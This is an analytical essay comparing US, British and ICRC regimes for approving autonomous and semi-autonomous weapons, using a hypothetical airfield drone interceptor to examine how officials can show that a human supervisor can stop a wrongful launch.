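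Before development, senior reviewers check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement, that engineers have plans to reduce failures and test the system, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that the tests are complete, that training and procedures are adequate, and that operators can understand the interfaces. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

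The airfield's interceptor would avoid this process because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. It would probably stay exempt even with a mode that launched automatically unless the supervisor objected, because the department also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only material targets such as drones. Defenders have good reason to want this exemption, since missiles can arrive too fast for people to authorise each shot. But Patriot batteries, which have the same kind of task, destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003.

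The testing duties still apply. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also retest it after changes to make sure its safety features still work. For the interceptor, a realistic test would include jamming, friendly aircraft close to the target, and a retrained classifier if the airfield's operators planned to use one.

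Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the central phrase as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never set a minimum level, and it lets the level differ between weapons and situations. This is reasonable for a rule that covers both torpedoes and drones, but it allows officials to approve a weapon without stating how many seconds its supervisor needs or what information must be on the screen.

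### The British safety case

British defence regulators put more of the burden on the people who want approval. Instead of completing a matrix, they have to make a convincing argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the airfield, the main claim might be that a supervisor can stop a wrongful launch. It would need supporting claims, each with evidence:

- The supervisor receives information that can expose the mistake. The evidence could be an analysis of which displays depend on the same sensor.
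- The supervisor recognises the mistake in time. This needs trials with ordinary crews, including tired ones.
- The abort arrives and works. Engineers could measure this with the link under jamming.

In this form of argument, the main claim fails if any supporting claim fails. This suits human control, because good radio performance cannot make up for a misleading screen.

The usual British test is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from workplace safety law, under which an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose radio identifiers for friendly drones and helicopters would cost the airfield £1 million and reduce the expected number of deaths over the system's life from 0.5 to 0.1. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the reduction of 0.4 expected deaths is worth £800,000. The cost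 exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the airfield should buy the identifiers. Officials must use judgement to decide how large a difference counts as gross.

A safety case can also be a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, only about a year old, had not properly identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence then made named senior officers personally responsible for risks to life in military aviation. This gives those officers a strong reason to read the safety case, but it does not show them what is missing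 from it.

British practice has also divided safety into two parts. A system is "safe to operate" if its design, construction and maintenance are sound. People "operate safely" if they have the right training and procedures and keep within the system's limits. Designers and maintainers supply most of the evidence that a system is safe to operate, and the operating organisation supplies most of the evidence that people operate it safely.

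Spayne and colleagues propose merging the two for autonomous systems. The argument for this is that software now makes choices that a crew used to make, so part of "operating safely" is already in the design. At the airfield, the software chooses whether to launch after two tracks merge, but the time the supervisor has to prevent it depends on the radio, the display and the shift pattern. The designers could show that the abort command works, and the base commander could show that every supervisor has passed the course, without either showing that a supervisor can stop the interceptor in 12 seconds.

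A merged case would force someone to test the whole loop. But with separate cases, each side knows what it must answer for. With a merged one, the manufacturer could blame a wrongful launch on the shift pattern, and the commander could blame the display. A merged case would therefore need a named owner for every claim. It would also have to be updated whenever the software or the way people use it changed, which could be often.

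### Limits set before the attack

A weapon can satisfy all these rules and still lose its link to its operator. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and other researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes more account of this. It treats human control as a combination of three kinds of measure. Commanders can limit the weapon itself, including its targets and where and how long it operates. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene.

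Limits on place and time reduce the number of chances for a mistake. Suppose an average of two friendly aircraft, evenly spread, are within 10 kilometres of the airfield at any moment, and the launcher stays armed for eight hours. Friendly aircraft then spend a total of 16 hours within its reach. Halving the radius to 5 kilometres cuts the area to a quarter, so the average falls to 0.5 aircraft. If the supervisor also arms the launcher for only half an hour, the total falls to 0.25 hours. The two limits cut exposure by a factor of 64 with the same classifier and supervisor, and the reduction does not depend on a working radio link.

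The limits would give the airfield less warning and leave it unprotected for longer periods. An attacker who discovered them could wait for the half hour to end. The limits also depend on facts that can change, since a helicopter can enter a zone that was empty when the commander chose it.

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states turn such limits into law. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and supervision that allows people to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. These recommendations cover weapons that select their own targets, so they would not apply to the airfield's interceptor unless someone added an automatic mode. They do not bind any state, and the ICRC leaves the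 exact time and distance limits to whoever applies them.

### What changed in 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 and calls for a review of the directive every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require that a human take the action or that the action come before the harm. For example, switching off a launcher after finding the wreckage of a friendly helicopter it had shot down would count as corrective action.

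Other parts of the memorandum could strengthen human control. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon told operators about these changes, those at an airfield would not have to discover by accident that a classifier had been retrained. The White House also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

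The military has not published the targeting doctrine it revised in April, and the only public edition dates from 2018. According to NDTV, the new edition acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that this calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any. Outsiders know the text only through NDTV's quotations, so they cannot tell what conditions accompany the passages on AI that starts an action while a human monitors it.

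Congress may set more specific requirements. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence act with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise the systems and to intervene or end an operation. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the systems would have to record their target selection data and logic. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

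The committee wants fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. That would suit a slow ground vehicle, but a supervisor who suddenly had to steer an interceptor 4 seconds from its target would probably do worse than the software. A reliable abort function would be more useful in that situation. Records of target selection would help investigators after an accident, including in cases like the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but only if the records survived the explosion or were received by radio before it.

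The most valuable proposal may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the military recorded a near miss whenever a supervisor refused to engage a false target, analysts could begin to measure what supervisors contribute, which they cannot do from a count of shootdowns. Pooling records would also help, because one airfield might have to track 3,000 friendly aircraft to see 60 wrong labels, while 30 airfields with the same classifier would need to track only 100 each. Crews would have to trust that reporting a near miss would not end their careers.

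The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Another section of the Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that tests weapons it wants may find problems sooner, but it also has a reason to pass those weapons.

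In early October nobody knew whether that section would be in the final act. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported from a memo of 30 November that the Pentagon was already building a similar command and that its planners were still allowing for Congress not passing the legislation they wanted. The committee's rules on intervention and near misses would also bind the Pentagon only if they became law.

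### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Another change would affect the airfield's interceptor more directly. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delay as an operational risk. A task force will also collect technical data, hazard assessments and approved remedies for use in every safety review of a counter-drone weapon.

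The armed services may no longer repeat a review of a counter-drone weapon in the same configuration and for the same use unless an important change has created a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and that officials should grant interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk.

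The argument for this is sound. If a drone destroys a fuel store while a launcher awaits approval, that is also a loss, and the risk matrix largely omits it. Repeating an identical review at fifty bases would waste scarce specialists' time. Sharing hazard assessments could also alert every other base with the same launcher to the airfield's discovery about merging tracks.

It can be hard to decide what counts as the same. Suppose a second airfield buys the interceptor in the same configuration and for the same purpose, but has a hospital next to it, so rescue helicopters cross its approach ten times a day instead of once a week. The weapon is unchanged, but the chance of a track swap could be 70 times higher. A retrained classifier raises a similar question, since the supplier may describe it as a routine update. In both cases, someone has to recognise a new risk before ordering the review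 that might have revealed it.

Shared assessments can also spread an omission. If the first team forgot that its own side flies the same drones as the enemy, every base that relied on its work would miss this too. Under MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that could kill never rates as low unless engineers eliminate it, so many interim approvals will depend on what officials consider "manageable".

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports changes to the lawyers' role in the process, mainly the removal of references to a deputy general counsel, but no change to the rule on repeated safety reviews. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Approving too quickly also carries risk, and a fair record would include both.

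### Evidence that a supervisor can intervene

The regimes differ most in what an applicant has to produce before an official may believe that a supervisor can stop the weapon.

| Regime | Evidence of intervention | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Analysis and tests to support the claim that an independent safeguard has time to act | How much time is enough, and whether a person counts as independent |
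| Unmanned systems precepts | A record that the design follows the precepts, or a reason for departing from them | Whether a human or software intervenes |
| Joint weapons safety review | Safety characteristics and test results across the weapon's life | How far to examine the supervisor's decisions |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic tests, understandable interfaces and trained operators | The "appropriate" level of human judgement |
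| British safety case | An argument, with evidence for each claim, about a stated use | Whether the argument convinces, and which precautions are reasonable |
| ICRC recommendations | Limits on use, and supervision that allows intervention in time | The size of each limit |
| Senate committee draft | A means to intervene, monitoring data and records of target selection | What data are "adequate" |

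None of these rules sets a minimum number of seconds or a success rate, and none requires designers to calculate the supervisor's share of responsibility with a measure like Douer and Meyer's. A single number for all weapons would make little sense, but an official could ask for a separate number for each weapon.

At the airfield, a timed trial could provide the evidence. In some runs, the target would identify itself as friendly after launch, at a moment the supervisor could not predict, and engineers would delay the link by as much as they expected jamming to. If about 300 such runs had no late or missing abort, that would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the abort would fail in fewer than one in 100 runs in those conditions.

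The official would also need to know which moments the trial left out. With two extra seconds of delay, an abort can work only if the target identifies itself in the first 3.5 seconds of the flight. A perfect score would therefore apply to less than a third of the flight. For the other 8.5 seconds, the airfield would have to rely on the checks it made before launch.
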